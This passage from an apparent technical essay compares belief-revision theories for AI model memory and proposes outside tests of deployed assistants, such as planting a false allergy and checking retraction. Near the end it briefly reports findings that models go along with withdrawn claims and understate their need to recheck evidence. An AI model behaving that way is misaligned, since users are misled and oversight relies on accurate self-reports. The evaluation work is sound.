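| Attribution | Permits: if the input is "Ana said $p$", Success requires belief only in that report | Permits: the report can rank high while $p$ ranks at the bottom | Permits: $p$ needs a justification, but a designer can let "Ana said $p$" suffice | Permits: a world where Ana said $p$ and $p$ is false can have rank 0 | Permits: the report raises $p$ only as far as Ana's assumed reliability warrants |
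| Grounding | Permits: the belief set has no record of support, so unsupported beliefs can stay | Permits: a ranking can make the warning depend on the allergy but needn't | Guarantees the absence of circles, but permits premises that the assistant made up | Permits: the initial ranks need no evidence | Permits: the initial probabilities need no evidence |
| Single Counting | Violates: an old copy that arrives after the letter counts as new and overrides it | Permits: the conditions don't say how a copy affects the order | Permits: copies add no strength, but one stored as a premise can outlast its source | Permits: setting the same firmness twice changes nothing, but adding firmness each time does | Guarantees, if the probabilities take the copying into account |
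| Neutral Use | Guarantees: only an input changes beliefs | Permits: a designer can rank beliefs by frequency of use | Guarantees: only a change in the justifications changes a label | Guarantees: ranks change only when the agent accepts an input | Guarantees: only new evidence changes a probability |
| Clean Retraction | Violates: contraction can't restore a belief that the claim displaced | Violates: the order selects what survives, so a displaced belief stays lost | Guarantees, if the links are complete and only one labelling is legal | Permits: the agent can undo a change if it recorded the old firmness and nothing else has changed | Permits: the agent can recalculate without the claim if it kept the other evidence |
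| Openness | Guarantees: revising by $\neg p$ removes $p$ at once | Guarantees: only logical truths are at the top | Violates: contrary evidence never removes a premise | Guarantees: every world has a finite rank | Permits: a probability of 1 can never fall |
| Testing | Permits: the theory begins when an input arrives | Permits: the order shows what would give way, not what to check | Permits: the links show which assumptions matter, not when to check them | Permits: low firmness can prompt a check, but no rule requires one | Permits: with costs and benefits added, the theory can calculate when a check is worthwhile |

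The AGM model has trouble with Clean Retraction when the retracted claim had replaced an earlier one. Suppose the assistant believes that Ana eats fish, then reads "I'm vegetarian" and drops that belief. Ana later explains that her sister typed the message. Contraction removes "Ana is vegetarian" but cannot add beliefs, so the assistant is left with no belief about whether Ana eats fish. A truth maintenance system can restore the old belief because it kept the justification for it.

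Truth maintenance fails Openness only for premises, which does little harm if every premise is a report, such as "Ana said she is allergic". None of the theories guarantees Attribution or Testing, because they describe only what to do with an input. The designer chooses what the input is and when to look for more.

### Conflicts and costs

Attribution conflicts with Success if the input is Ana's claim itself. Applying Success only to the report that she made the claim removes the conflict, but it also removes the guarantee of Openness. The AGM model guarantees Openness because the agent must accept any contrary claim. Once a filter can reject claims, a bad filter could preserve an error forever. For every belief of this kind, the filter must therefore accept the opposite from at least one possible source. For the allergy, that source could be a test result with Ana's name on it.

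Clean Retraction conflicts with the need to explain past advice. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a memory's origin, updates, retrievals and later influence should all remain open to inspection, and acknowledges that this makes it harder to keep memory compact. The historical record satisfies Clean Retraction only if it doesn't influence other answers. The safest design keeps withdrawn claims out of ordinary prompts and retrieves them only when Ana asks about the past or a new entry might restore them.

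A retraction can also stop halfway, for example if the software fails after correcting three of five entries. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) handles this by carrying unfinished repairs forward:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Desc}^{*}(C_t \cup D_{t-1}) \cap V_{\text{artifact}}$$

Here $C_t$ contains the sources that have just changed, $D_{t-1}$ contains the checks that failed last time, and $\mathrm{Desc}^{*}$ contains everything that depends on either. The system reviews whichever of these are stored products, $V_{\text{artifact}}$. Without $D_{t-1}$, it would stop reviewing the two uncorrected entries as soon as it moved on to the next change.

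A score that the system has adjusted many times is difficult to correct in this way. Zhu and Wu criticise Hindsight, another memory system, for strengthening beliefs with a single number and keeping no earlier versions of them. If Ana withdraws one of the messages that raised such a number, the system can't tell how much to subtract, so it has to keep the evidence and recalculate.

Testing costs the user time and privacy. If $q$ is the chance that an answer would change what the assistant does, $L$ the harm this would prevent, and $c$ the cost of asking, a question is worthwhile when

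$$qL > c$$

Asking about Ana's allergy before she takes an antibiotic easily passes this test, but asking whether she still likes mushrooms usually doesn't. If the assistant had 5,000 entries about her and asked about 1% of them each month, she would get 50 questions a month. The burden of a question also depends on the setting, since one about her health could appear on a screen her colleagues can see. Looking up the answer in her medical records would spare her the question, but the assistant needs her permission for that.

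The assistant must also remember the answer. In Wang and colleagues' Tether, when a newer version of a component raises doubt, a successful check doesn't remove that doubt, so the agent may have to repeat the check at every later request. Repeated checks are acceptable in a software tool, but Ana wouldn't want to answer the same question about her allergy every week.

Computation is a smaller obstacle than the complexity results suggest. According to *From Doyle to AGM*, exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Exact Bayesian updating can take exponential time when several paths connect the same claims. Checking Grounding requires neither. Software can mark all the external evidence, then mark each entry that has at least one justification whose parts are all marked, repeating this second step until no new entries are marked. Entries that only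 support each other never get a mark. With 5,000 entries and three links each, this means following about 15,000 links, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, although recording the links correctly is much harder.

### Testing a deployed assistant

An outside tester without access to a commercial assistant's weights can still compare accounts that differ in only one respect. This takes many accounts because the assistant's answers vary from run to run. A tester would need roughly 60 accounts in each group to reliably distinguish a 10% error rate from a 30% one.

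Attribution is the easiest property to test. The tester mentions a misconception in one chat, then asks a neutral question about the subject in another. If wrong answers are more common than in accounts where the misconception was never mentioned, the assistant is treating the user's claim as evidence about the world. MIST used this design on separate memory systems, and it would also work on a finished product.

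In the test for Single Counting, both groups state the same false allergy once. One group then asks for a packing list, a medical summary and a note to a dentist, all based on that allergy. Finally, every account uploads the same negative test result. If the allergy stays in memory more often for the group with the extra documents, the copies have added weight to the original claim.

Testing Neutral Use requires a way to retrieve a memory without creating new ones. ChatGPT's temporary chats can draw on memory without adding to it, so one group could ask 20 questions about the allergy in such chats before uploading the letter. If a product lacks such a mode, an outside tester can't separate the effect of using a memory from the effect of the new text, and the company would have to run the test internally.

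To check grounding, an auditor needs access to the stored entries and the full history. The auditor can then compare each entry with everything that came before it, and should follow Liu and Zhao's rule that earlier memories aren't independent evidence. Checking only the messages an entry cites would produce many false alarms. When Liu and Zhao gave Gemma-4-31B more of the history, it accepted 95.5% of the valid memories with incomplete citations, up from 58.0%. The visible entries may also omit things the assistant still uses, so an audit that finds no errors in them isn't conclusive.

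A test of Clean Retraction compares users who make a claim and then withdraw it with users who never make it. The two groups should get similar answers to everything except questions about what they said earlier. The test should include requests that assume the withdrawn claim is true, because Chao and colleagues found that models often go along with these even when they have the new evidence. It should also include conclusions that still have another reason behind them after the withdrawal. Asking the assistant whether it needs to recheck the evidence can't replace this test, because on the two logic tasks in Park and colleagues' experiment, models reported less need to recheck in the cases where they made more mistakes.

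Openness is difficult to test from outside because it requires only that some evidence would change a belief, without specifying which evidence. If the clinic's letter changes the assistant's belief, the property holds for that belief, but if the letter fails, stronger evidence might still succeed. The company can check more directly whether any claim has a probability of 1, whether a filter compares new documents with the old beliefs they contradict, and whether any entry is permanently protected.

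To check the Testing property, the tester can plant a false belief that matters, such as that the user has an allergy, and put a negative test result in a file that the assistant has permission to open. Over several simulated months, the user asks for help with colds, prescriptions and travel. The tester records how often the assistant opens the file or asks about the allergy before giving advice that depends on it. Someone has to set the minimum rate in advance, because "sometimes" doesn't specify one. The tester should also count unnecessary questions, since an assistant that questioned everything would otherwise get a perfect score despite being very frustrating to use.
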